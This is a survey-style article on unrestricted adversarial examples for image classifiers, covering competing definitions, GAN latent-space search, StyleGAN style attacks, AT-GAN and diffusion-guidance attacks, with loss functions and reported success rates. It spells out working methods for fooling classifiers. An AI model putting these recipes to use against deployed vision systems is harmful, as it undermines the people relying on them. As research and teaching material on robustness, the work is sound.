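# Adversarial images made with generative models

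## What counts as an unrestricted adversarial example

An unrestricted adversarial example is an image that people label clearly and an image classifier labels wrongly, with no limit on how far its pixels lie from those of any existing image. An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "goldfinch" or "hermit crab". Classifiers that do very well on ordinary photographs still fail on pictures built to make them fail, which are called adversarial examples.

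In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that a change to a photograph too slight for people to notice could alter the label a neural network gave it. Most attacks and defences of the next few years dealt with slight changes of this kind. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) instead used a generative model, which produces new images, to make pictures from scratch, and looked for the ones that a classifier got wrong. Working without an original photograph changes what researchers have to check, and the field now has several conflicting definitions of an unrestricted adversarial example.

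### The pixel budget

A digital colour photograph is a grid of pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. In a norm-bounded attack, the attacker starts from an existing image x and may change it by no more than a fixed budget ε, measured by a mathematical norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single brightness value, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, and the ℓ0 norm counts the pixels that differ.

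The usual ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs, is 4/255, meaning that no brightness value may change by more than 4 steps out of 255. For CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, it is 8/255. Both figures come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers trained to resist such changes, which *VanillaBench* (2026) describes. Even within the small ImageNet budget, AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks, reduced the accuracy of one ConvNeXt network from the leaderboard from 75.0% to 53.6% on a sample of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, according to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026).

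The budget ε lets researchers test attacks without asking people to label every altered image. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an adversarial example in the broadest sense as any image on which the classifier's answer differs from that of an oracle, a function that returns an image's true label, or "garbage" if the image has no clear label. In practice the oracle is a group of human judges, who would have to label every candidate image, so researchers settled on a narrower definition. They start with a labeled test photograph that the classifier gets right, allow only changes within ε, and count a success whenever the classifier's answer changes. If no change within ε can alter the true label, nobody has to look at the altered images, and a computer can score an attack on thousands of photographs.

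### When the old label no longer holds

Even a change within a budget can alter an image's correct label. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For each of 100 test digits, a program found the closest image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and altered the original towards it within an ℓ∞ budget. Forty people shared the labelling, and the team counted a label as changed when at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new one. On a scale where 1 is the full range from black to white, 21% of the labels changed with a budget of 0.3 and 37% with a budget of 0.4. One of the researchers also edited digits by hand within the 0.4 budget, and 88% of those labels changed.

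Those budgets are about twenty times the ImageNet one, and digits are simple shapes, so the result does not carry over directly. Smaller budgets can also change what an image appears to show, though. Tramèr and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain print, and "shower curtain" is itself an ImageNet class. For CIFAR-10, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a classifier with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a record at the time. People also misread many of the altered pictures that this classifier got wrong, so some of the attack's recorded successes were pictures that no longer matched their labels.

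A better measure of similarity than pixel distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a perfect one is as hard as classifying the images correctly. If a measure always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, anyone could classify a new image without error by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

Without a perturbation budget, a generated image has no original label to carry over. A generator prompted with "bicycle" may produce a tangle of spokes that nobody would call a bicycle, and a classifier that gives it another label has made no mistake. A person therefore has to check what the image shows. A success rate, the share of attempts that count as successful, means little for generated images unless the reader knows whether people checked the labels. If nobody did, the rate may count the generator's failures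 as the classifier's.

Studies differ in how much agreement they require from the judges. Song and colleagues showed each image to five crowd workers, who could also press "N/A", and took the majority answer. On ordinary MNIST digits, this answer matched the known label 99.6% of the time. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a public contest between attackers and defenders in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. They required at least three judges and excluded any image on which even one was unsure. An image that only three of five judges recognise would pass under the majority rule but fail under the unanimous one.

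### Definitions that disagree

Song and colleagues write f for the classifier and o for the oracle, and 𝒪 for the set of images to which the oracle gives a label, which they take to be all images that look realistic to people. The unrestricted adversarial examples for f are then the set

{x ∈ 𝒪 : o(x) ≠ f(x)}

that is, every image with a clear human label that the classifier gets wrong. Norm-bounded examples, as Song and colleagues define them, all belong to this set. So-called fooling images do not: these are patterns or patches of noise to which a classifier confidently gives a label, and people see nothing in them.

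The formula includes neither an attacker nor an original photograph, so an ordinary snapshot that the classifier gets wrong belongs to the set, although nobody designed it to fool the classifier. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, instead count any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. They sort attackers by how much freedom each has. The most constrained attacker receives a picture and may change it only in ways that people cannot detect. Another may change the picture visibly, as long as its content stays the same. An attacker with more freedom supplies their own picture, which only has to look real or contain something in particular, such as a cat of any kind. The least constrained attacker may use any input.

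Gilmer and colleagues complained that most research on defences assumed the tightly constrained attacker without naming a real one who worked that way. In one of their examples, a pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture or film it off a television screen because the audience will tolerate this, so a limit of a few brightness steps per pixel is irrelevant. Song and colleagues give a similar example, in which an attacker replaces a stop sign with a new one in a different size or typeface that drivers still recognise.

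Whether the attacker must begin from somebody else's picture is the point on which later definitions differ. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing with human raters how natural such images look, require a source photograph. It must have exactly one correct label, and the classifier must get it right. The attacker transforms it in some way that no pixel norm describes, and the result is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

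1. People give it the same label as the source photograph.
2. The classifier gives it a different label from the one that people give.
3. Its average human rating for looking modified lies within a tolerance Δ of the rating for unmodified source images. Fazlija and colleagues use Δ = 0.2 in their own analysis.

Fazlija and colleagues explicitly exclude images made from scratch, which have no source photograph. They cite the work of Song and colleagues as an example, even though Song and colleagues introduced the term "unrestricted adversarial example" for such images.

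Fazlija and colleagues present their definition as a precise form of what earlier benchmarks, including Brown and colleagues' contest, meant informally. The definition fits the contest badly, because the rules accepted any unambiguous picture of a bird or a bicycle and did not require an original image. It does fit a large body of work that recolours or retextures existing photographs. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) uses "unrestricted" in much the same way, allowing large pixel changes as long as the image keeps the meaning of the one it came from. The definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) is even further from Song and colleagues' definition. Its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning describes an adversarial example made at deployment time as a modified test sample that resembles the original.

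*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) distinguishes three formal definitions of an adversarial example, given an original image x and an altered image x′. In a "prediction change" example, the classifier's answer on x′ differs from its answer on x. In a "corrupted instance" example, its answer on x′ differs from the true label of x. In an "error region" example, its answer on x′ differs from the true label of x′. Only the error-region definition still applies when there is no original image, and Song and colleagues use it.

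*NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025), which describes an attack that uses a diffusion model, divides adversarial examples in another way. It calls an image unconstrained if the classifier's label differs from the oracle's, constrained if it is also within ε of some natural image, and natural if it is itself a natural image that the classifier gets wrong. An example of the natural kind is a picture of a shark lying on sand, which a classifier that has learned to associate sharks with open water may well mislabel. Natural examples are a subset of the constrained ones, because a natural image is at distance zero from itself, and constrained examples are a subset of the unconstrained ones. Under Song and colleagues' definition, natural examples are not a subset of the norm-bounded ones, because a norm-bounded example must start from an image that the classifier labels correctly.

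The wide definition, from Song and colleagues, includes the narrow one, because any image that meets the three SCOOTER conditions is also one that people label one way and the classifier another. It can therefore cover both images generated from scratch and heavily edited photographs, but it does not address whether an image looks unedited.

### How few images a budget covers

How much wider is the wide definition? Brown and colleagues made an estimate in an appendix to their contest proposal. They considered images 229 pixels on a side, which makes 52,441 pixels, and gave each pixel one of 256 values, so that there are 256^52,441 possible images. An ℓ∞ budget of 16 leaves each pixel about 32 permitted values, so at most 32^52,441 images lie within the budget of any one photograph. The 2014 ImageNet competition had 40,152 test photographs. If their neighbourhoods hardly overlap, the share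 of all images that lie within the budget of at least one of them is at most

40,152 × 32^52,441 / 256^52,441 = 40,152 / 8^52,441 ≈ 10^-47,354

Brown and colleagues give the share as 1/10^4494, which is an arithmetic slip, though the share is negligible however it is calculated. The logarithm of 8 to base 10 is about 0.903, and 52,441 times that is about 47,359. Accounting for the 40,152 photographs takes less than five off this exponent, so the share should be about 10^-47,354. The calculation also has two smaller inaccuracies. A shift of up to 16 steps either way allows 33 values, including no change, which makes the share roughly 10^-46,650. And real photographs have three colour values per pixel, which with 32 values each would make it about 10^-142,072.

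The number shows less than it seems to, because nearly all of those 256^52,441 images are static that no person would label, and static is not an adversarial example under anybody's definition. The share that matters is that of recognisable pictures, which nobody knows how to count. A simpler argument is more convincing. A photograph of a goldfinch taken tomorrow will almost certainly differ by more than 16 steps, at some pixel, from every photograph in the test set, so a guarantee that holds only near the test photographs does not cover it.

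### Generators and latent vectors

Random pixel values almost always produce static, so an attacker who wants a new, recognisable picture needs a generator, which is a model that turns random numbers, often together with a class label or text prompt, into an image. The random numbers behind an image are its latent vector, and the space of all such vectors is the latent space. Latent space is useful to an attacker because a small move in it tends to change the picture meaningfully, while a small change to the pixels mostly adds speckle.

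A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a latent vector into an image, and the discriminator learns to distinguish real images from generated ones. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Some GANs also accept a class label, so a user can request a "7" and vary the latent vector to get different handwriting.

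A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many steps. To train the model, researchers add varying amounts of noise to real images and teach a network to estimate the clean image from the noisy one. The network can also generate an image from noise in a single step, but Collins and colleagues note that the results are usually worse than those of many small steps.

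Guidance is an extra term added at each of those steps to push the image towards a class or a prompt. One form, classifier guidance, takes the push from a separate classifier that can read noisy images. The more common form needs no classifier. At each step the diffusion model estimates the noise twice, once with the label and once without, and the sampler uses

estimate without label + ω × (estimate with label − estimate without label)

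where ω sets the strength. At ω = 1 this is just the estimate with the label, and a larger ω exaggerates whatever the label contributed. Strong guidance departs from the mathematics that justifies diffusion sampling in the first place, and yet it often gives better-looking pictures.

Inversion reverses the generation process by finding a latent vector from which the generator reproduces a given photograph. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) is an automatic score of how far apart two sets of images are in a neural network's internal features, with lower scores meaning the sets are closer. Because FID compares whole sets of images, it cannot be used to judge whether a particular picture shows a bicycle.

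### What the attacker knows, and what defenders do

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the classifier's weights and can compute exactly how each change to the input affects the output. NIST recommends studying this case because it tests a system against the worst-case adversary, even though few real attackers know so much. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights and can at most submit images and see the classifier's outputs, which may be full confidence scores or only the final label. A black-box attacker can also use transfer, which means making an image that fools a classifier they have the weights for and hoping it also fools the target.

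Adversarial training is the most common defence. At each stage of training, the developer attacks the current classifier and adds the attacked images to the training data with their correct labels. This is slow, and NIST notes that the resulting classifiers usually lose some accuracy on ordinary images. How well it works also depends on which attacks the developer uses, and most published work uses norm-bounded ones. Purification leaves the classifier unchanged and uses a generative model to rework each incoming image, in the hope of removing adversarial changes.

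A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a stated size alters the classifier's answer on a given image. One method is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the image and returns the classifier's most frequent answer. Another is formal verification, which analyses the network's arithmetic directly. NIST describes it as computationally demanding and hard to scale to large networks.

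Such a proof guarantees that the answer stays the same within the stated distance, not that the answer is right. One certified MNIST classifier in Tramèr and colleagues' study had a proven accuracy of 87% under any ℓ∞ change up to 0.4. On digits that the team edited by hand within that limit, it agreed with the human labellers 12% of the time. The proof was sound, but the classifier kept giving the original label to digits that people now read as something else.

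## Searching the latent space of a GAN

Song and colleagues built their 2018 attack around a GAN, then the leading kind of image generator. They give the generator a label, say "7", so its image should be a 7. Then they adjust the latent vector until the classifier under attack gives the image a different label. This is a white-box attack because the adjustments depend on the classifier's weights.

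The generated images were small, at most 64 pixels on a side. The success rates below are nearly all from 2018 and 2019, and they are mainly of historical interest because generators and classifiers have changed a great deal since. The basic idea of searching a generator's inputs for ones that produce images the classifier gets wrong is still relevant.

### A generator that accepts a label

Song and colleagues used an auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN), which adds a classifier c to the usual generator g and discriminator. The generator takes a latent vector z and a label y and returns an image g(z, y). Each entry of z is drawn independently from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The classifier learns to predict the class of both real and generated images. During training, the generator's loss falls when the discriminator scores its image as real, and also when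 c assigns the image the label y.

They trained one AC-GAN on each of three datasets: MNIST, SVHN (house numbers cropped from Google Street View) and CelebA (about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, which they sorted into male and female). They chose digits and gender because crowd workers find these labels less ambiguous than the classes of CIFAR-10. They trained the generators on all the images, including the test sets, because they assumed a real attacker could collect plenty of data, but they trained the classifiers under attack only on the training sets.

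### The search and its three loss terms

The attacker picks a source class, which the picture should show, and a target class, which the classifier should report. The search then runs as follows:

1. Draw a random latent vector z⁰ and set z = z⁰.
2. Generate the image g(z, y_source) and pass it to the classifier.
3. Compute a loss, which is a number that falls as the attack gets closer to success, and work out how it would respond to a small change in each entry of z.
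4. Move z a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This is gradient descent, and the networks' own weights stay fixed throughout.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, between 100 and 500 in the experiments.
6. If the classifier now reports the target class, keep the image. Otherwise draw a new z⁰ and start again.

The loss has three parts, ℒ = ℒ₀ + λ₁ℒ₁ + λ₂ℒ₂, where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the second and third:

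- ℒ₀ = −log f(y_target | g(z, y_source))
- ℒ₁ = (1/m) Σᵢ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0)
- ℒ₂ = −log c(y_source | g(z, y_source))

Here f(y | x) is the attacked classifier's confidence in label y for image x, c(y | x) is the auxiliary classifier's confidence in the same label, and m is the number of entries in z.

ℒ₀ rewards images that fool the classifier, falling from about 4.6 when the classifier gives the target class 1% confidence to about 0.01 at 99%. Without it, nothing would push the search away from its starting point, and it would mostly return ordinary 7s that the classifier gets right. An attacker who will accept any wrong label can replace ℒ₀ with a term that rewards confidence in the most likely wrong class.

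ℒ₁ keeps z near its random starting point. It adds no penalty for an entry that moves by up to ε, and beyond that the penalty grows in proportion to the excess. Song and colleagues included it for variety, because without it the search may end at the same picture for a given class, however many starting points the attacker draws. Entries can still move further than ε if that lowers the rest of the loss enough. Against one MNIST classifier they used λ₁ = 50 and ε = 0.1. If z has 128 entries, raising the target confidence from 1% to 99% lowers ℒ₀ by 4.6, which offsets the penalty for a total overshoot of about 11.8 across all entries, or 0.09 each. Each entry could therefore move nearly twice ε before the penalty outweighed the gain.

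ℒ₂ is meant to keep the image in the source class. Without it, the search can make the attacked classifier output "1" by pushing a generator conditioned on 7 to draw something close to a 1. ℒ₂ discourages this by penalising images that the auxiliary classifier does not recognise as a 7. It helps only if the two classifiers make different mistakes, which Song and colleagues hypothesise they do.

They did not always need the third term. They set its weight, λ₂, to 100 on SVHN and CelebA but to 0 in every MNIST experiment, where only the generator's training and the starting-point penalty kept the digit in its class. Even when the term is used, c may assign the intended class to a picture that a person would not recognise, so people need to judge the images at the end of the search. The crowd workers confirmed the intended label for at least 84% of the images made against each defended classifier,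 and the rest count as failed attacks.

### Adding pixel noise

In a second version of the attack, Song and colleagues add a small amount of adjustable noise to the generator's output:

g(z, τ, y) = g(z, y) + ε_attack · tanh(τ)

The variable τ has one entry per pixel value. The tanh function maps any number to between −1 and 1, so the noise can change each pixel value by at most ε_attack. The search now adjusts z and τ together to lower the loss. It can use the latent vector to change the shape of a digit and the noise to make fine adjustments that the generator could not produce.

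The method assumes that the noise is too small to alter the true label. The limit was 0.03 on SVHN and CelebA, but 0.3 on MNIST, where pixels range from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Tramèr and colleagues showed with their digits that a change of that size can alter the true label, so the noisy version needs human labels just as much.

The noisy version also contains the ordinary pixel attack as a special case. Suppose that the attacker replaces the GAN with a lookup table, so that a request for "7" with z = 12 returns the twelfth 7 in the test set. The latent vector is now just an index. Let λ₁ grow without limit, so that moving to another index becomes infinitely expensive, and set λ₂ to 0. Only τ is left to adjust, and the loss becomes

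−log f(y_target | x + ε_attack · tanh(τ))

where x is the test photograph that the table returned. This is a norm-bounded attack on x with an ℓ∞ budget of ε_attack. It closely resembles the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step on the pixels, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and trims any change that exceeds the budget. In this picture, a pixel attack uses a generator that can only reproduce photographs it already has. Song and colleagues suggest that attacks which shift colours or add eyeglass frames also fit the scheme, each with its own choice of generator.

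### Why a small latent change can be enough

Song and colleagues explain the attack by extending an older argument about pixels. Take a classifier with two classes that decides by the sign of a score s(x), and suppose that the score is nearly linear:

s(x) ≈ w·x + b

where w holds one weight per pixel. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, changes the score by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. Each contribution is tiny, but they all push the same way, and a picture has many pixels.

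Now put the generator in front of the classifier. The score becomes a function of z, which they also treat as nearly linear:

s(g(z, y)) ≈ w_g·z + b_g

Moving every latent entry by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by ε · Σ|w_g,i|. With 128 latent entries, weights of size 0.1 and steps of 0.1, the shift is

128 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.28

If the attacker chose each step's direction at random, the contributions would mostly cancel, and the typical shift would be 0.01 × √128 ≈ 0.11. Lining up the steps with the weights makes the shift about eleven times as large. Song and colleagues write the shift as ε·m, which omits the size of the weights and would give 12.8 here.

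Whether 1.28 is enough depends on how confident the classifier was initially. If the score is the logarithm of the odds, a change of 1.28 would be enough to change the classification of a picture that the classifier had placed in the right class with 78% confidence. A picture classified with 99% confidence has a score of about 4.6, and the same weights would require steps of 0.36.

Latent search works so well because each entry of w_g combines the classifier's response with the generator's. A small move in one latent entry can change hundreds of pixels together and still produce an image that looks like handwriting. The number of dimensions alone cannot explain the result, because a 28-by-28 digit has 784 pixels and this example has only 128 latent entries. With the same weights and steps, the pixel attack would shift the score by 7.84.

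The argument rests on several assumptions:

- The generator is ideal, so every latent vector with the label 7 produces a real 7.
- The classifier is right about the picture at the starting point.
- The combined score stays close to linear over the whole step.
- The latent vector has many entries, and their weights are not too small.

The argument relies mainly on the first assumption, which guarantees that moving the starting vector never changes the true label. Song and colleagues state the second assumption for all starting vectors. Taken literally, this would rule out their conclusion, because the shifted vector is also a possible starting vector, so the classifier would be correct on its image too. The argument only requires the classifier to be correct at the vector that the attacker drew.

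### When the generator is imperfect

In practice, generators sometimes produce the wrong image. If the attacker asks for a 7 and the classifier labels the result a 1, either the classifier is wrong or the generator has produced a 1. Song and colleagues argue in an appendix that the classifier is more likely to be wrong, because a generator turns a few numbers into many while a classifier turns many into a few, and functions of the first kind should be harder to disturb.

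To support this, they bound the effect of a small input change on a random linear function with m inputs and n outputs, whose weights are independent and no larger than K. With probability at least 1 − δ, no input change of up to ε per entry shifts the outputs, on average, by more than

4εK √(m(m log 2 + log(1/δ)) / n) + εKm

The bound decreases with n and increases with m, as it must for the argument to work. However, it is weaker than a bound that needs no probability. If no weight exceeds K and no input changes by more than ε, then each output changes by at most εKm, and so does their average. The term that depends on n only adds to εKm, so the proposition does not show that having more outputs makes a function more stable.

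The intuition behind it is sounder than the proof. If the weights are independent and average zero, a step that lines up with the weights behind one output is almost random with respect to the others. Across hundreds of outputs, the average shift is then closer to the 0.11 in the example above than to the 1.28. A classifier with ten outputs gets less of this protection. But the comparison treats the slopes of trained networks as independent random numbers, and it compares a latent step with a pixel step, which are in different units. Song and colleagues call their assumptions relatively strong and acknowledge that they have not proved the result for non-linear functions.

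In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) generated digits with an ordinary GAN, without any attack, and kept the ones that a certified MNIST classifier labelled differently from the requested class. Crowd workers agreed with the requested class for 66% of these images, which suggests that most were classifier errors, but about a third were not clear mistakes.

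### Changing the layers of StyleGAN

Song and colleagues' search changes the picture only through z, so the attacker can't choose whether the slant of a digit or the background changes. *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) gives the attacker more control by moving the search inside the generator. The paper uses StyleGAN, a GAN that makes pictures of up to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and separates the broad features of an image from its fine detail.

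StyleGAN first converts z into an intermediate vector w with an eight-layer network. Each layer that draws the picture then receives its own version of w, called a style, instead of z itself. In a StyleGAN trained on bedrooms, the styles of the first layers set the camera angle, the middle ones the furniture, and the last ones the colours and materials. Each drawing layer also receives random noise, which fills in small details without changing the overall composition.

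The attack starts from a random picture, takes the class that the classifier considers least likely, and updates the styles and noise to make that class more likely:

- style ← style − ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to the style)
- noise ← noise − δ · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to the noise)

The sign function discards the size of the gradient, so every number moves by the same amount in each round, as in the linear argument. The step sizes were ε = 0.004 and δ = 0.2 on LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes and objects. The attacker can update the styles, the noise or both, and can restrict the changes to some of the 18 layers.

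Over 1,000 randomly chosen images, changing the styles fooled the LSUN classifier after 6.8 rounds on average, and changing the noise fooled it after 3.7. An average style attack therefore moved no style value by more than about 0.03. Making the classifier choose a particular wrong class took 9.1 rounds for styles and 4.5 for noise.

The attack reduced the accuracy of undefended classifiers to 0.0%, from 88.9% on ordinary LSUN images and from 95.7% at telling men from women in CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution set of celebrity faces. Because the attack keeps updating each picture until the classifier gets it wrong, the number of rounds is a better measure of how easily the classifiers were fooled than their final accuracy. Poursaeed and colleagues ran similar attacks on models that outline or locate objects, where small changes to the generator's internal values also caused large errors.

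Altering the noise changed the pictures almost invisibly, while altering the style could recolour a room, change a pose, or add and remove objects. For LSUN, the majority label from crowd workers matched the intended one on 99.2% of the images, so the classifier's errors there were genuine. Poursaeed and colleagues report no such check for the faces, where it mattered more because in some examples the attack removed a man's beard or made a woman's features more masculine. A classifier that changes its answer on such a face may be responding to a real change in the evidence.

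### Training the generator to attack

Both of these attacks run a new search for every image. *AT-GAN* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) instead retrains the generator to produce an adversarial image from any latent vector, without a search.

The training has two stages. In the first, Wang and colleagues train an AC-GAN in the usual way and keep its generator, G_original. In the second, they copy it to make G_attack and continue training the copy with a new loss, αL_a + βL_d:

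- L_a is low when the attacked classifier assigns G_attack's image the wrong label that the attacker wants.
- L_d is the average ℓ2 distance between G_attack's image and the image that G_original makes from the same latent vector and label, with a little random noise added.

The constants α and β balance fooling the classifier against staying close to the original picture. After training, the attacker needs neither the classifier nor its gradients to make more images. Generating 1,000 digits took 0.2 seconds, not counting the second stage of training, while Song and colleagues' search took at least two and a half minutes.

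Wang and colleagues compared their method with Song and colleagues' search and with PGD on several classifiers. The table gives the range of success rates on the classifiers that had only normal training.

| Dataset | Classifiers | PGD | Song and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 91.7–100.0% | 67.7–82.0% | 98.7–99.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 85.4–100.0% | 66.8–96.5% | 96.1–99.9% |
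| CelebA | 3 | 87.9–100.0% | 90.6–99.2% | 97.1–98.4% |

The retrained generator did better than the latent search on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. But PGD usually matched or beat the retrained generator on normally trained classifiers, so the table gives no reason to prefer the generator where a pixel attack is allowed.

These rates do not include a check by human judges. Dunn and colleagues object that Wang and colleagues assumed every image kept its intended label, which Dunn and colleagues consider unlikely. Dunn and colleagues retrained their own generator to attack a small, undefended MNIST classifier, had crowd workers check the images, and got a success rate of 90%.

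Wang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect realistic images by proving that if L_d becomes very small for every latent vector, the attack generator's images follow almost the same distribution as the original generator's. But an attack generator that reproduces the original's images also fools the classifier no more often than the original did. The attack therefore works only to the extent that L_d stays above zero, a case the theorem does not cover. In *AT-GAN*'s examples of attacks aimed at one chosen wrong label, the images visibly differ in shape from the original generator's.

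### Why the pictures get worse

Song and colleagues use the AC-GAN's discriminator in training but not in the search. None of the three terms in their loss involves it, so no term falls when an image looks more real. One of the conference's reviewers thought their sample digits looked tampered with, or at least clearly distorted.

Adding a realism term is not enough, because it conflicts with the attack. Dunn and colleagues trained a GAN from scratch with two losses, one for realism and one for fooling a classifier, and measured the cosine similarity between the network updates from each loss (1 means the same direction, −1 the opposite). The similarity moved towards −1 during training, whereas two random directions in a network of that size would rarely score beyond 0.001 either way. The conflict was much milder when they first trained the GAN for realism alone and then added the fooling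 loss. Even then, the fooling loss tended to dominate, and almost every generated image was misclassified but visibly unrealistic. To keep the digits recognisable, they had to apply the fooling loss at only a random share of the training steps.

*Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers* shows which changes a classifier's gradients lead to when the search is unconstrained. Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022) trained StyleGAN2, the successor to StyleGAN, on MNIST digits and looked for the style values that most reduced a classifier's confidence in the true class. Of the ten most influential, three added noise, three deformed the digit, three hid parts of it, and one made it fainter. Most of these changes also make a digit harder for people to read. Half the digits in the generator's training set were blurred and noisy, so it could easily produce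 noise, but the deformed and partly hidden digits did not come from those two corruptions.

Editing the styles directly can also make images less convincing. The version of StyleGAN2 that makes the largest images normally computes all 9,088 style values from one vector of 512 numbers. An attack that changes these values independently can reach combinations that no such vector would produce, and that the generator was therefore never trained to turn into convincing pictures. Le Coz and colleagues found that image quality was lower far from the centre of the style space, and they left the most distant samples out of their accuracy measurements. Poursaeed and colleagues took tiny steps that kept their images close to the starting pictures, which probably explains why so few became unrecognisable.

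Poursaeed and colleagues say Song and colleagues' images are of lower quality because the attack requires two classifiers to disagree and because a small change in z can produce a large, unrealistic change in the picture. The first reason cannot explain the distorted MNIST digits, since the auxiliary classifier's term had zero weight in those experiments. The attacker cannot easily avoid the sensitivity to z, because it also lets a small latent step fool the classifier.

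All of these attacks compute gradients through the classifier, but later ones don't need to. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022) searches StyleGAN2's latent vectors without the classifier's weights. Another reviewer of Song and colleagues' paper doubted that the approach would scale to ImageNet, because GANs struggled with large and complex pictures. Dunn and colleagues did it a year later by retraining BigGAN, the best ImageNet generator of the time, to attack a ResNet-152 classifier. Within 40 training steps, the classifier gave a wrong label to more than 99% of the generator's pictures. Making it give one chosen wrong label to more than 10% of them took about 100 steps, and the generator's Inception Score, an automatic measure of image quality on which higher is better, typically fell from 70 to 12. Dunn and colleagues collected human labels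 only for their digits, so it is unknown how many of the ImageNet pictures still showed what the generator was asked to draw.

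## Guiding a diffusion model towards a wrong prediction

Diffusion models overtook GANs at generating ImageNet images in 2021, when Dhariwal and Nichol reported an FID of 4.59 at 256 by 256 pixels in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*. They also give an attacker more places to interfere. A GAN produces its image in one pass, so a small change to its inputs can distort the whole image. A diffusion model removes noise over many steps, so the attacker can change the unfinished image slightly at each step and let the remaining steps correct any flaws this introduces.

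### Denoising steps and the score

To train a diffusion model, developers mix a clean image x₀ with random noise n:

x_t = α_t·x₀ + β_t·n, where α_t² + β_t² = 1

The index t runs from 0 (a clean image) to T (almost pure noise), and α_t shrinks towards zero as t rises. A network learns to estimate the noise in x_t. Subtracting its estimate n̂ and rescaling gives a predicted clean image:

x̂₀ = (x_t − β_t·n̂) / α_t

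Generation runs backwards from x_T, and one reverse step is

x_{t−1} = μ(x_t) + σ_t·ε

where the mean μ(x_t) is a weighted mix of x_t and x̂₀, ε is fresh random noise, and σ_t sets how much of it the sampler adds. A popular variant called DDIM can set σ_t to zero. The starting noise then determines the whole image, and the model needs fewer steps.

The score of a noisy image is the gradient of its log-probability, ∇ log p(x_t). It points in the direction in which images become more probable fastest. As Ho and Salimans (2022) explain in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, the noise estimate already contains it:

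∇ log p(x_t) ≈ −n̂ / β_t

Adding noise leads away from probable images, so the opposite direction leads back to them.

### Adding a classifier's gradient

A user who wants a picture of class y needs the score of x_t given y. By Bayes' rule, p(x_t | y) is proportional to p(x_t) times p(y | x_t), the probability that a classifier assigns to y. Taking logarithms and gradients turns the product into a sum:

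∇ log p(x_t | y) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(y | x_t)

The diffusion model supplies one term and the classifier supplies the other. This is classifier guidance. Dhariwal and Nichol work out what it does to a single reverse step. Write x for x_{t−1}, μ for the step's mean, σ for its noise level, and g for the gradient of the classifier's log-probability at μ. If the log-probability is nearly a straight line over the short distance that one step covers, then

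- the diffusion model contributes −(x − μ)² / 2σ²
- the classifier contributes g·(x − μ)
- the sum is −(x − μ − σ²g)² / 2σ², plus a constant

The new step therefore has the same shape as the old one, with its mean shifted by σ²g. Dhariwal and Nichol multiply the shift by an adjustable strength s, so the mean becomes μ + s·σ²·g. The straight-line assumption becomes reasonable as the number of steps grows, because each step is then smaller.

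An attacker can turn guidance into an attack by replacing the usual classifier with the one under attack, f, and the desired class with a wrong one. The gradient of f then pushes the image towards a misclassification, while the diffusion model keeps it looking like the class the attacker asked for.

Even ordinary classifier guidance resembles an adversarial attack. *Generative Models* (2026) calls the classifier's term the "adversarial gradient". Ho and Salimans suspected that classifier guidance might improve FID and the Inception Score partly by fooling the image classifier behind both measures. However, Dhariwal and Nichol report that they could raise the guidance strength about tenfold without producing adversarial examples. Unlike an attacker's target, their guiding classifier had been trained on noisy images.

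### A one-dimensional example

Suppose that an image is a single number x that follows a standard normal distribution, and that the target classifier's log-probability for the wrong class rises by 0.5 for every unit of x. With guidance strength s, the log-probability of x, up to a constant, is

−x²/2 + s·0.5·x = −(x − s/2)²/2 + s²/8

This is again a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, but its mean is now s/2. A strength of 2 moves the mean by one standard deviation.

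The table shows what the attacker gains and loses at the new mean, assuming the classifier gives the wrong class a 1% probability at x = 0.

| Strength | New mean | Wrong-class probability there | Density there without guidance, relative to the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.6% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.7% | 0.14 |
| 10 | 5 | 12% | 0.000004 |

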